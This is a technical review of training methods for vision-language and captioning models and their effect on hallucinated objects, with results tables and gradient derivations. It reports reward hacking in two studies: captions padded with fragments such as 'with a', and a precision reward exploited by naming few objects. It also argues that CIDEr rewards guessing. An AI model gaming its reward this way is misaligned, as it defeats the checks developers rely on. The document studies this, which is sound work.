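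The evidence that LLaVA-Chef names ingredients more precisely comes from its developers' qualitative analysis of example recipes. In the thesis *Knowledge graph enhanced large language models for food computing*, Mohbat (2025) goes further and calls the model's recipes more accurate than those of earlier models and often better than human-written ones. Mohbat also lists hallucination among language models' remaining problems.

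A later comparison weakens the scores as evidence about images. *KERL* (Mohbat and Zaki, 2025) describes a food recommendation system whose recipe writer, KERL-Recipe, can't process images. Mohbat and Zaki built KERL-Recipe on Phi-3-mini, a small language model, and trained only a small set of added parameters.

| Model | Input | BLEU-1 | SacreBLEU | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Chef | Title | 0.283 | 0.116 | 0.193 | 0.094 |
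| LLaVA-Chef | Image and ingredients | 0.337 | 0.156 | 0.232 | 0.203 |
| LLaVA-Chef | Image, title and ingredients | 0.366 | 0.170 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| KERL-Recipe | Title | 0.292 | 0.072 | 0.171 | 0.100 |
| KERL-Recipe | Title and ingredients | 0.405 | 0.154 | 0.241 | 0.347 |

Without an image, KERL-Recipe scored 43% higher on CIDEr than LLaVA-Chef did with one. It scored slightly lower on SacreBLEU and about the same on ROUGE-L. The two are built on different language models, so this comparison doesn't test the training penalty, but it does show that a recipe model can score much higher on CIDEr without getting better at recognizing food in images.

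The table also suggests that the higher scores come from including the ingredients in the input, since a recipe that repeats them will share many words with the reference. LLaVA-Chef's CIDEr was 0.094 with only a title and 0.242 with the image, title and ingredients. KERL-Recipe gained even more when it received the ingredients, without an image.

Mohbat and Zaki report 11 scores for each of these models. Ten measure overlap with the reference recipe, and the eleventh, perplexity, measures how predictable a text is. None counts the ingredients in a generated recipe that are absent from both the photograph and the prompt.

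### Weights from similarity scores in other tasks

The dialogue experiments by Tiwari and colleagues are a cleaner test of this kind of weight, because they include human ratings and a comparison with plain cross-entropy. The researchers object that the standard loss penalizes "nice" as heavily as "rice" when the reference word is "good". They therefore scored each generated reply by how similar its BERT vector was to that of the reference reply. In a second version, they also counted the reply's similarity to the preceding conversation, which made up 30% of the score on MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about hotels, restaurants and trains.

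These are the results for Llama 2, an open language model from 2023, on MultiWOZ. Three researchers who had not worked on the paper rated 50 replies from each model on five qualities, from 0 to 5. The last column is the average.

| Training loss | BLEU | BERTScore | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 13.31 | 63.92 | 3.96 |
| Weighted by similarity to the reference | 14.93 | 64.57 | 3.97 |
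| Weighted by similarity to reference and conversation | 13.80 | 61.52 | 4.12 |
| With a learned estimate of the score | 14.52 | 65.38 | 4.26 |

Weighting the loss by similarity to the reference raised BLEU by 1.6 points but did not change the human rating. Raters gave higher scores to the version that also took the conversation into account, although its BERTScore was the lowest of the four models. With only 50 replies per model, a difference of 0.16 could be due to chance, but the automatic scores and human ratings did not rise and fall together.

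The last row goes beyond rescaling. Here Tiwari and colleagues train an additional component, which takes the model's output probabilities and predicts the similarity score from them. Because this estimate *s* depends smoothly on the probabilities, it has a gradient of its own. One term of the loss is (1 − *s*) times the cross-entropy loss, and if training passes gradients through the estimate, that term contributes

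$$(1-s)\,\nabla_\theta L_{CE}\;-\;L_{CE}\,\nabla_\theta s$$

The first part is ordinary loss weighting. The second moves the model towards outputs with a higher predicted score, whether or not they use the reference's wording. Raters liked this version best, but it is also the most vulnerable to errors in the predicted score.

A reply could be rated better without being better supported. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a four-star hotel in the north of the city. The model trained with plain cross-entropy offers "two hotels in the north and one in the moderate price range". The reply from the model trained with the learned estimate names two hotels as meeting the criteria, the Ashley Hotel and the Lovell Lodge, and offers to book one. Tiwari and colleagues present this reply as more contextualised, but the models had only the dialogue and no hotel database. Neither name appeared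 in the user's messages or in the reference reply, which stated only that several guesthouses were available. The names must have come from the training dialogues, and the model could not check whether those hotels had four stars. This is a single selected example, but a similarity score would be unlikely to detect the problem, because a confident and specific answer about hotels closely resembles the right kind of answer.

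Weights can also be computed from the reference captions alone. *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (Phan, Henter and colleagues, 2017) shows that replacing the model's own captions with human ones in reinforcement learning yields a cross-entropy loss in which each caption is weighted by its reward. Training this way is much faster because the model doesn't have to generate captions, and the paper uses it as a preliminary stage.

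A consensus metric such as CIDEr gives a human caption a high reward if it resembles the other captions of the same video. Weighting the loss by this reward might reduce invented details in a way that LLaVA-Chef's weight does not. If one of 20 people names the singer in a clip and the other 19 write "a man is singing", the caption with the name gets less weight, so the model is trained less strongly to supply names. A caption that correctly mentions a dog in the background would also get less weight if the other 19 don't mention the dog, because the weight depends on agreement between captions, whether or not the video supports the detail.

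The complete method of Phan and colleagues raised the best CIDEr score on MSR-VTT, a video captioning benchmark, from 47.3 to 54.2. The method includes reinforcement learning after the weighted stage, so the gain can't be attributed to the weighting alone. CIDEr was also used both to define the training objective and to measure the result, so the gain provides little evidence about invented content.

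### Weighting the words that depend on the image

All of these weights come from similarity between texts. *Improving Visual Sensitivity of LLMs on Multimodal Machine Translation* (Mąka, Andruszkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) instead gave extra weight to the words for which the image matters. The task was translating image captions, with the image available to resolve ambiguities. For example, the English word "glasses" is "Brille" in German if it means spectacles and "Gläser" if it means drinking glasses, and a picture usually shows which.

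They measure image dependence before training, by running the original model on every reference translation under different conditions. For token *j* of the reference, with earlier tokens *y<sub>t&lt;j</sub>*, source sentence *x* and image *C*, one measure compares the probability with and without the image:

$$\text{PCXMI}_j=\log\frac{q(y_j\mid y_{t<j},x,C)}{q(y_j\mid y_{t<j},x)}$$

A variant, CPCXMI, has the probability with a random image from the training set in the denominator. Both are noisy, so Mąka and colleagues take the larger of the two as the image dependence *a<sub>j</sub>*. The loss for each token is then multiplied by

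$$w(a_j)=\begin{cases}1+\alpha & \text{if } a_j>\tau\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With *α* set to 8, a selected token counts nine times as much as any other. The threshold *τ* depended on the model and language, and was 5 for Qwen3-VL 8B translating into German.

With natural logarithms, a value above 5 means that the correct image makes the token at least 148 times as probable. If "Brille" and "Gläser" were equally likely in the comparison condition, each with a probability of 0.5, neither could score above 0.69. Even a word with a 1% chance in that condition could not pass the threshold. The method therefore gives extra weight only to words that the model would hardly ever have chosen without the correct image. Mąka and colleagues found suitable thresholds between the 80th and 90th percentiles of the highest value in each training sentence, so only 10–20% of the sentences contained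 a token with extra weight.

The gradient is still a rescaled version of the ordinary one and still points to the reference, but the multiplier now varies within a sentence. LLaVA-Chef always gives "the" and "onions" the same weight, while here a word that comes from the picture can have nine times the weight of the words around it.

Mąka and colleagues tested the result on CoMMuTE, a set of ambiguous English sentences. Each sentence comes with an image and two translations, only one of which fits the image. A model is correct if it gives the fitting translation the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows this accuracy and the BLEU score for Qwen3-VL 8B, averaged over three training runs.

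| Translation into | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weighted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | BLEU | 34.8 | 39.0 | 38.4 |
| German | Accuracy | 75.3% | 69.3% | 77.2% |
| French | BLEU | 47.1 | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| French | Accuracy | 75.0% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Czech | BLEU | 26.8 | 36.2 | 36.5 |
| Czech | Accuracy | 74.0% | 78.0% | 80.2% |

For German, ordinary fine-tuning improved BLEU by more than four points but made the model worse at using the image. The same happened with the study's two other models, Qwen3-VL 4B and the older IDEFICS 9B. But in French and Czech, ordinary fine-tuning improved both BLEU and the model's use of the image. Mąka and colleagues suspect that German is close enough to English for a model to learn the translations without relying much on the image, but they did not test this.

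Weighting the loss gave higher accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning in all nine combinations of model and language. The gain over the original model was much smaller in German. The German test has 300 questions, so the rise from 75.3% to 77.2% is about six more correct answers. The reported error estimates cover variation between training runs but not the choice of questions, and a different set of 300 could easily shift the result by a couple of percentage points.

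Other ways of making a model use the image worked about as well, and the differences between the leading methods were not statistically significant. Word dropout, which deletes random words from the English sentence during training, reached 76.0% in German, 85.3% in French and 80.8% in Czech with the same model. Combining word dropout with the weighted loss on the smaller Qwen model raised its German accuracy from 77.0% to 78.8%, so the two methods seem partly complementary, though BLEU fell by half a point.

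The BLEU differences were poor evidence of worse translation. Mąka and colleagues examined French translations of MSCOCO captions, where weighting had lowered Qwen3-VL 8B's BLEU score the most compared with ordinary fine-tuning. In most of the sentences with the largest drops, the weighted model's translation was acceptable but differed from the reference, for example by using a synonym or a different tense. Ordinary fine-tuning had produced more translations that matched the reference word for word.

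CoMMuTE measures whether a model uses the image, not whether it hallucinates. A model could choose "Gläser" correctly every time and still mention a nonexistent bench when describing an image of a street. The model generates no text in this test and only compares two translations prepared by people. Translation also leaves little room for hallucination, because what the output should contain is already in the source sentence.

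Still, this weight may suit captioning better than one based on BLEU, because it gives extra weight only to words that the image makes more probable. If a reference caption names the friend at the other end of a phone call, the photograph does not make the name more probable, so the name gets no extra weight. The word "phone" might get some, because the phone is visible. The name keeps its normal weight of 1, so the model still learns it. Lee and Hwang's method would exclude the name from training, because it leaves out the tokens that the image helps least.

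Both methods rely on the model to identify the words that need the image. Mąka and colleagues acknowledge that theirs favours tokens for which the model already uses the image well. If a small model can't make out the handbag in a photograph, the image won't raise the probability of "handbag", and the word gets no extra weight even though it describes something visible. They suggest that a separate model with better vision could select the tokens, or that the values could be updated during training, but they tried neither.

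## Experiments that use CIDEr as the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model on captions it writes itself, rather than on the reference texts used in loss weighting. For short captions of photographs, the usual method was self-critical sequence training. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) used it to raise CIDEr, and the method became a common second stage of training after cross-entropy.

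### Self-critical sequence training

Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes a caption for an image, drawing every word at random according to its probabilities.
2. It writes another caption for the same image, this time always taking the most probable word (the "greedy" caption).
3. A program computes the CIDEr score of both captions against the human references.
4. If the sampled caption scored higher than the greedy one, training makes it more probable. If it scored lower, training makes it less probable.

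The method estimates the gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta L\approx-\,\bigl(r(w^s)-r(\hat w)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(w^s)$$

where *w<sup>s</sup>* is the sampled caption, *ŵ* the greedy caption, *r* the CIDEr score, and *q<sub>θ</sub>*(*w<sup>s</sup>*) the probability that the model gives to the sampled caption. The loss *L* is the model's average CIDEr score with a minus sign. CIDEr has no useful gradient of its own, but the formula only needs the gradient of the caption's log-probability, which is easy to compute.

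Subtracting the greedy score does not change the average direction of training. For any number *b* that doesn't depend on the sampled caption, the effect over all possible captions *w* is

$$\sum_w q_\theta(w)\,b\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(w)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_w q_\theta(w)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The subtraction makes training much less noisy. CIDEr is never negative, so without the subtraction, a training step could raise the probability of a poor caption but never lower it.

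The photograph of the woman on the phone shows what one update can do. The caption with the invented bench had a CIDEr score of 0.87, and the correct caption had 0.54. Two different models wrote them, but suppose that one model wrote the correct caption greedily and sampled the one with the bench. The difference is then 0.33. At each position *t*, the gradient for the raw score of word *k* is

$$\bigl(r(w^s)-r(\hat w)\bigr)\bigl(q_k-\mathbf 1[k=w^s_t]\bigr)$$

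Suppose that after "sitting on a", the model gives "chair" a probability of 0.5, "couch" 0.3 and "bench" 0.2. The gradients for their raw scores are 0.165, 0.099 and −0.264. If one training step subtracts these gradients from the scores, the probability of "bench" rises from 0.20 to 0.27. Real steps are much smaller. If the model had produced the bench caption by greedy decoding and the correct one by sampling, the reward difference would be −0.33, and training would make the correct caption less probable.

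This gradient has the same form as the one for a weighted loss, except that the model's own word replaces the reference word and the multiplier can be negative. Training can therefore directly lower the probability of an invented word. But every word in the caption still has the same multiplier, so "woman" and "bench" become more probable together. Training separates their effects only over many samples, as each word appears in captions with high and low scores.

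Using this method, Rennie and colleagues raised the CIDEr score of a simple captioning model, FC, from 90.9 to 106.3 with greedy decoding. They also trained separate versions on BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, and each did best on the metric used to train it. Training on METEOR raised METEOR from 24.1 to 25.9 but lowered CIDEr to 80.5.

They also encountered reward hacking. At first, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" produced most of the gains, despite the clipping and length penalty in CIDEr-D. Counting the marker that ends a caption as a word solved the problem, because a caption that stops after "with a" no longer matches the end of any reference.

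### Invented objects before and after CIDEr training

Three studies compared CHAIR scores for models, all from 2022 or earlier, with and without CIDEr as the training reward. Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) tested five models. In *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021), Biten, Gomez and Karatzas trained two designs, UpDown and AoA, with and without a list of detected objects as extra input. Their UpDown has the same design as TopDown-BB in the 2018 study. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022), Dai, Liu and colleagues tested larger models that had learned from millions of images with text before learning to write captions.

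The table shows results on the same 5,000 MSCOCO test images.

| Study | Model | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | CHAIR<sub>s</sub> before | CHAIR<sub>s</sub> after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rohrbach and colleagues | LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| | FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| | Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| | TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| | TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |
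| Biten and colleagues | UpDown | 108.4 | 121.5 | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| | UpDown with object list | 112.7 | 124.7 | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| | AoA | 111.0 | 127.2 | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| | AoA with object list | 110.0 | 119.6 | 7.1% | 7.8% |
| Dai and colleagues | OSCAR Base | 117.6 | 134.2 | 13.0% | 13.5% |
| | VinVL Base | 129.3 | 140.4 | 10.0% | 10.9% |
| | VinVL Large | 130.8 | 140.9 | 10.5% | 10.6% |
| | OFA Large | 140.5 | 149.5 | 8.9% | 8.1% |

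CIDEr rose in all 13 cases. The share of captions with an invented object rose in nine, fell in three and stayed the same in one.

Many of these changes are small. With 5,000 images and a rate of about 10%, the random choice of images could produce a difference of up to about 1.2 percentage points. The true margin is probably narrower, because both versions of a model describe the same images. The increases for Att2In, TopDown, TopDown-BB and UpDown exceed 1.2 points, but none of the decreases do. The evidence that CIDEr training can increase hallucination is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can reduce it.

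Biten and colleagues go further and state that self-critical training makes models hallucinate more, but their own results vary by model. They trained four versions of UpDown with the object list, three of them partly on captions in which they had swapped one object for another to weaken the language prior. After CIDEr training, CHAIR<sub>s</sub> fell slightly in all four versions but rose in the four corresponding versions of AoA.

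Hallucination increased most on unfamiliar objects. Dai and colleagues tested two of their models on NoCaps images that show kinds of objects missing from the MSCOCO training captions. For VinVL Base, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 21.2% to 32.1%, while CIDEr improved from 83.1 to 87.5. For OFA Large, which had become slightly more accurate on familiar objects, the share rose from 10.2% to 12.4%, while CIDEr improved from 103.2 to 113.1.

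In one example, OFA Large added a nonexistent mirror to its description of a dresser only after CIDEr training.

### Whether CIDEr rewards guessing

Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr doesn't penalize invented objects enough, so training can increase both the score and the number of these objects. Dai and colleagues speculate that CIDEr encourages plausible phrases that resemble the references, and that the models give more detail at a greater risk of error. Neither study tests its explanation directly.

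The way CIDEr is calculated makes it plausible that using it as a reward encourages hallucination. A simplified example gives every content word the same weight and ignores longer phrases and the length penalty. If a caption has four content words, and two of them occur in a reference that also has four, it scores 0.50. Adding a fifth word raises the score to 0.67 if the reference contains that word and lowers it to 0.45 if not. Adding the word therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of a match is above 24%. If all four of the caption's words already match a reference with five, the threshold is 47%.

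A model can therefore raise its average score by naming objects that are more likely than not to be missing from the reference. Some of these objects will be in the image, since caption writers leave out much of what they see, but others will be invented.

If each affected caption contains one invented object, dividing CHAIR<sub>s</sub> by CHAIR<sub>i</sub> gives a rough estimate of the number of objects named per caption. For TopDown, this estimate rose from about 1.38 to 1.55, while CHAIR<sub>i</sub> rose from 6.1% to 8.8%. At the old error rate, the extra objects would have raised CHAIR<sub>s</sub> only to 9.4%, not 13.6%. If the model still named the same objects as before and merely added some, about 31% of the additions were invented, as one would expect if training had taught it to guess.

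For VinVL Base on unfamiliar objects, the same calculation gives about nine more objects per 100 captions but 11 more hallucinated ones. Guessing therefore does not fully explain the increase in hallucination, and the model probably also replaced some correct words with wrong ones. Training on MSCOCO references may have made it more likely to mention objects that are common in MSCOCO.

The exceptions are harder to explain. CIDEr also discourages guesses with a very low chance of a match, so a model that makes many of them could improve. This fits FC, which often invented objects before CIDEr training and improved slightly, but LRCN invented them even more often and did not improve. Better object recognition might also help by reducing guessing. That would fit OFA Large and UpDown with the object list, but AoA had the same kind of list and got worse. The explanation works well for TopDown,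 but it doesn't predict which other models will get worse.

CIDEr training also makes models more certain of their captions, right or wrong. Rennie and colleagues showed groups of four models a photograph of a boat in an unusual setting. The group with attention, a mechanism for focusing on parts of the image, described the boat correctly only after CIDEr training, and the average probability it gave to each word of its top caption rose from 29% to 82%. A group of FC models was wrong before and after, yet its average probability rose from 37% to 69%. This is only one image, but greater certainty about wrong captions would make word probabilities less useful for detecting invented objects.

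Wang, Pan and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to counter these problems in *Convolutional Auto-encoding of Sentence Topics for Image Paragraph Generation*. They warned that models trained only on scores such as CIDEr often invent objects, and they combined CIDEr with a reward for coverage, the share of common objects in the reference paragraph that the generated paragraph also mentions. This reward discourages vague descriptions but does not penalize extra objects, so a model could raise its coverage by guessing more objects.

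### What the comparisons leave open

The decoding method can reverse the result. Rohrbach and colleagues' figures come from beam search, while self-critical training compares samples with greedy captions. Att2In was the CIDEr-trained model that invented fewer objects with greedy decoding than with beam search. Its greedy captions had a CHAIR<sub>s</sub> of 10.8%, the same as the cross-entropy version's captions with beam search. Beam search lowered the rate for every cross-entropy model, so the cross-entropy Att2In must have scored above 10.8% with greedy decoding. CIDEr training therefore reduced invention when both versions used greedy decoding.

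Biten and colleagues did not use beam search, and UpDown still got worse (up 1.8 points), so beam search does not explain all of the increases. The 2018 result for the same design was close (up 2.1 points), which makes this the best-replicated finding of the group.

Differences between training runs are another problem. Rohrbach and colleagues report two cross-entropy versions of TopDown, with CHAIR<sub>s</sub> scores of 8.4% and 10.8%. This 2.4-point gap is larger than every change in the table except TopDown's own. Several runs of each model would show how much of a change is due to the reward, but the table has only one result for each version.

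Dai and colleagues mostly used models that other developers had released, and fine-tuned only OSCAR themselves. The two released versions of a model may differ in training length or settings as well as in the reward. Biten and colleagues trained their own models, which gave them more control, but they kept the version with the best CIDEr-D score on validation images. An earlier or later version might have had a slightly lower CIDEr score and fewer hallucinations.

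The object lists also limit the results. CHAIR covers 80 categories on MSCOCO, and Dai and colleagues used 139 on NoCaps. If CIDEr training replaces an invented guitar, which is not on the MSCOCO list, with an invented chair, which is, CHAIR counts a new error although the number of invented objects is the same. CHAIR also treats any object mentioned in a reference caption as correct, which could favour models trained to resemble the references. These effects work in opposite directions, and the published scores do not show which is larger.

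### CIDEr and similar rewards since 2025

There seems to be very little work from 2025 or 2026 that trains a current vision-language model on CIDEr or BLEU alone and also measures hallucination. CIDEr is a poor reward for models that write paragraphs. Many sampled descriptions would score zero against long references, and if they all do, the model has no differences in reward to learn from. With short references, the length penalty would push the model back towards captions of about ten words.

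CIDEr still appears as a reward for short captions. Liang (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning*, replaced the self-critical method with GRPO, which many developers now use to train language models. For each image, the model writes several captions (five in this experiment), and GRPO compares each score *r<sub>i</sub>* with the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_5)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\ldots,r_5)}$$

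The result *A<sub>i</sub>* replaces the difference from the greedy score. A further penalty keeps the model close to its original version. Because the formula divides by the spread of the scores, a set of captions whose scores differ by 0.01 can have as much influence as a set whose scores differ by 0.30. An invented detail that raises CIDEr very slightly could therefore produce a large update.

Liang trained a small captioning model on MSCOCO. Its CIDEr score was 84.3 after cross-entropy training, 97.6 after self-critical training and 100.0 after GRPO. Its SPICE scores, in the same order, were 16.4, 16.4 and 17.1. In the 2018 tests, SPICE was the score most closely related to the absence of invented objects. All of Liang's measures compare captions with references, so they don't show whether GRPO reduces invention.

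Developers also combine CIDEr with other rewards. *MGRL-RSCC* (2026) reports training a model to describe what changed between two satellite or aerial images of the same place taken at different times. The reward includes CIDEr, the average of four BLEU scores, and a separate check of whether the caption correctly indicates that the scene changed or stayed the same. This check covers false reports of change, which CIDEr and BLEU could miss if the caption shares many words with a reference.

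Nguyen and colleagues provide the closest evidence on hallucination in a larger model. They trained InstructBLIP with a reward for naming the right objects, then added rewards for similarity to the reference captions.

| Reward | BLEU | BERTScore | CHAIR<sub>i</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct objects | 1.5 | 86.9 | 6.8% |
| Correct objects and BERTScore | 1.8 | 90.5 | 6.9% |
| Correct objects, BERTScore and METEOR | 6.6 | 92.4 | 6.9% |

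The similarity rewards raised BLEU more than fourfold and left the share of invented objects almost unchanged. Part of the BLEU gain may come from shorter captions, since Nguyen and colleagues warn that METEOR can favour shorter captions when the references are short. The experiment had only one run per version, but it suggests that similarity rewards need not lead to more invented objects when another reward checks the objects. It did not test similarity rewards alone, so it does not show their effect without that check.

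Other recent results suggest that the problem is not specific to CIDEr. *CCCaption* (2026) reports that CapRL 3B, a captioning model trained without a reward for correctness, scored 0.86 points (1.27%) lower on a hallucination test than Qwen2.5-VL 3B, the model it started from. The drop is small, and the comparison is again between two released models. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva used no quality score and trained captioning models only to make the end marker less probable, so that captions became longer. On one dataset, the average caption from a version of BLIP-2 grew from about 10 to 29 words. The captions included more relevant detail, but hallucinations also increased.

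## Experiments that reward correct objects

CIDEr doesn't check a caption against the image, so training can raise a model's CIDEr score even as its captions mention more objects that aren't in the image. Rewarding the model for naming the right objects is more direct. Nguyen and colleagues did this with InstructBLIP and found that the most obvious such reward fails badly.

### Two rewards for naming objects

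That reward is 1 − CHAIR<sub>i</sub>, the share of the mentioned objects that are in the image (precision). A model can raise it by naming fewer objects. Suppose a photograph shows a man, a dog, a bench, a bicycle and a car. A caption that mentions only the man gets a reward of 1.0. A caption that mentions the man, the dog, the bench, the bicycle and an invented handbag gets 0.8, although it names four of the five objects in the photograph.

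Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose the Object Consistency Score (OCS), which is the F1 of precision and object recall:

$$\text{OCS}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The table compares the two rewards for four captions of the same photograph.

| Objects named | Correct | 1 − CHAIR<sub>i</sub> | Recall | OCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
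| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

OCS does not eliminate the incentive to guess. If a caption names *n* objects, *k* of them correctly, and the image contains *m*, then OCS is 2*k*/(*n* + *m*). Adding an object that has a probability *p* of being in the image raises the expected score if

$$\frac{2(k+p)}{n+m+1}>\frac{2k}{n+m},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{\text{OCS}}{2}$$

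Adding another object to the caption with four correct objects out of five raises the expected reward if that object has more than a 40% chance of being in the image. With 1 − CHAIR<sub>i</sub> as the reward, the chance would have to exceed the caption's current precision, 80%. The caption that mentions only the man already has a precision of 1, so adding an uncertain object can only lower its expected 1 − CHAIR<sub>i</sub>.

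### PPO, the soft prompt and the drift penalty

Nguyen and colleagues left InstructBLIP's parameters unchanged and trained a soft prompt, a set of 20 vectors placed before the instruction. These have the same format as the vectors the model uses for words, but they can take any values, so training can adjust them gradually.

They had first tried ordinary written prompts, such as an instruction to describe only what is clearly visible. These lowered CHAIR<sub>i</sub> from 25.8% to 20.9%, but also lowered recall from 71.3% to 63.1%.

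They trained the soft prompt with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. The model writes a caption of up to 150 tokens, and OCS is available only once the caption is complete. PPO therefore uses a second network, the value network, to predict the final reward from an unfinished caption. The advantage *A<sub>t</sub>* of a token is an estimate of how much better the caption turned out than the value network had predicted before that token. If the predicted reward drops when the model writes "bench", that word can get a negative advantage while the words before it do not. In self-critical training, by contrast, every word in a caption has the same multiplier.

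PPO also limits how far one batch of captions can change the model. For each token, it maximises

$$\min\bigl(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\bigr),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{q_\theta(a_t)}{q_{\text{old}}(a_t)}$$

where *q*<sub>old</sub> is the probability the token had when the model wrote the caption, and *q<sub>θ</sub>* is its current probability. With the usual *ε* of 0.2, a good token that had a probability of 0.10 earns nothing more once its probability passes 0.12.

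OCS ignores grammar, so a bare list of objects could score as well as a proper description. Nguyen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty at every token for drifting from the original model:

$$\hat R_t=R_t-\lambda\sum_k q_\theta(k)\log\frac{q_\theta(k)}{q_0(k)}$$

Here *R<sub>t</sub>* is OCS for the last token and 0 for all others, and *q*<sub>0</sub>(*k*) is the probability the original model gives to word *k*. Suppose that after "sitting on a", the original model gives "chair" a probability of 0.8 and "bench" 0.2, and training changes these to 0.95 and 0.05. The sum is then 0.09. With *λ* at its starting value of 0.1, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.009, so the change increases the total reward if it raises the expected OCS by more than that. *λ* changes during training to keep the drift near a target of 0.05.

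PPO normally needs three large networks: the model in training, the value network and the original model. In this experiment, all three share one frozen copy of InstructBLIP, and the trained parts are about 0.01% of its size. Training took about a day on eight GPUs.

### Results with InstructBLIP

The table shows the results on MSCOCO test images.

| Reward | CHAIR<sub>i</sub> | CHAIR<sub>s</sub> | Recall |
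|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.1% | 60.9% | 71.3% |
| 1 − CHAIR<sub>i</sub> | 6.3% | 14.4% | 20.6% |
| OCS | 6.8% | 17.8% | 70.2% |

The first reward led to reward hacking. CHAIR<sub>i</sub> fell by more than three quarters, but the captions mentioned only about a fifth of the objects in the images. OCS achieved almost the same CHAIR<sub>i</sub> and kept nearly all of the recall.

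Naming so few objects did little to prevent errors. Recall was 71% lower with the first reward than with OCS, but the share of captions with an invented object was only 19% lower.

Nguyen and colleagues report a reduction of up to 41%, by which they mean percentage points. CHAIR<sub>s</sub> fell from 59.1% for the original model to 17.8%, a relative reduction of 70%. The original model's score is 59.1% in this comparison instead of 60.9%, probably because the prompt was different, since the two values match InstructBLIP's scores on two different prompts for long captions.

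In one example, the original model described a skier and added a snowboarder doing a trick, a group of spectators and a chairlift. After training, it wrote that the skier was alone on the slope.

Captions also became shorter, averaging 81 tokens instead of 110. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the missing text was mostly redundant or invented, and the stable recall supports this, at least for the 80 MSCOCO categories. But invented objects tend to come late in a caption, so cutting off the original model's captions at 81 tokens might also have lowered CHAIR considerably. The study does not include this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from anything other than shorter captions.

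### Object scores and similarity scores moved separately

Adding BERTScore and METEOR to this reward raised BLEU without changing CHAIR<sub>i</sub>. BERTScore had the same weight as OCS, and METEOR had a tenth of that weight. The reverse also happened, with CHAIR<sub>i</sub> improving over the original model's score while the similarity scores hardly moved.

| Reward | CHAIR<sub>i</sub> | BLEU | SPICE |
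|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.8% | 1.1 | 10.9 |
| OCS | 6.8% | 1.5 | 11.0 |
| OCS, BERTScore and METEOR | 6.9% | 6.6 | 14.6 |

BLEU reflected almost none of the improvement in accuracy from OCS. It then rose much higher with the similarity rewards, which did not improve accuracy further.

Nguyen and colleagues did not test the similarity rewards alone. They also added the rewards when CHAIR<sub>i</sub> was already low, which left less room for it to fall further.

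### Other images, another model and detected objects

The method also reduced hallucination on Visual Genome, where CCEval showed the share of invented objects falling from 22.3% to 15.6% and the share of descriptions containing one falling from 72.0% to 43.0%. With LLaVA instead of InstructBLIP, CHAIR<sub>i</sub> on MSCOCO fell from 22.5% to 7.7% and CHAIR<sub>s</sub> from 62.7% to 22.2%, while BLEU barely changed (3.0 to 3.1). Nguyen and colleagues do not report recall after training for either experiment, so some of these gains could come from the models naming fewer objects.

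In the main experiments, the list of real objects came from human labels, which most photographs don't have. Nguyen and colleagues therefore repeated the training with lists from YOLO object detectors, counting only objects detected with at least 70% confidence.

| Source of the object list | CHAIR<sub>i</sub> | CHAIR<sub>s</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 6.8% | 17.8% |
| YOLOv11x | 7.8% | 22.3% |
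| YOLOv8x | 7.8% | 25.5% |

Detected objects were thus almost as useful as human labels, as measured by CHAIR<sub>i</sub>. A detector's mistakes affect the reward. If it misses a small cup, training penalises a caption that correctly mentions the cup, and if it reports a cup that isn't there, training rewards a caption that mentions it.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gap between the two detectors to YOLOv11x's greater accuracy. This is uncertain, because the detectors differ by less than a point on standard tests and the study trained each model only once. Another run with the same detector might have differed by as much. The half-point gap in CHAIR<sub>i</sub> between the two rewards could also be chance, but the 50-point gap in recall is far too large for that.

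The starting model also matters. LLaVA-NeXT, a 2024 successor to LLaVA, had a CHAIR<sub>i</sub> of 13.0% and a recall of 68.2% without this training. Newer models may therefore have less to gain than InstructBLIP did.

### CHAIR-DPO

CHAIR can also serve to choose between two answers instead of scoring one. Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, used it this way to build preference pairs:

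1. The model writes two answers to the same question about an image.
2. A detector lists the objects it finds in the image, using the 80 MSCOCO categories.
3. A program computes the CHAIR<sub>i</sub> of each answer against that list.
4. The answer with the lower CHAIR<sub>i</sub> becomes the preferred one. If the scores are equal, the program discards the pair.

Nearly 90% of the pairs were ties, and removing them left about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5 7B. This also improved most of the hallucination scores, since the model learns an arbitrary preference from a tied pair.

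The selection has the same weakness as the 1 − CHAIR<sub>i</sub> reward. For the photograph with five objects, it would rank the answer that mentions only the man above the one that mentions four real objects and a handbag.

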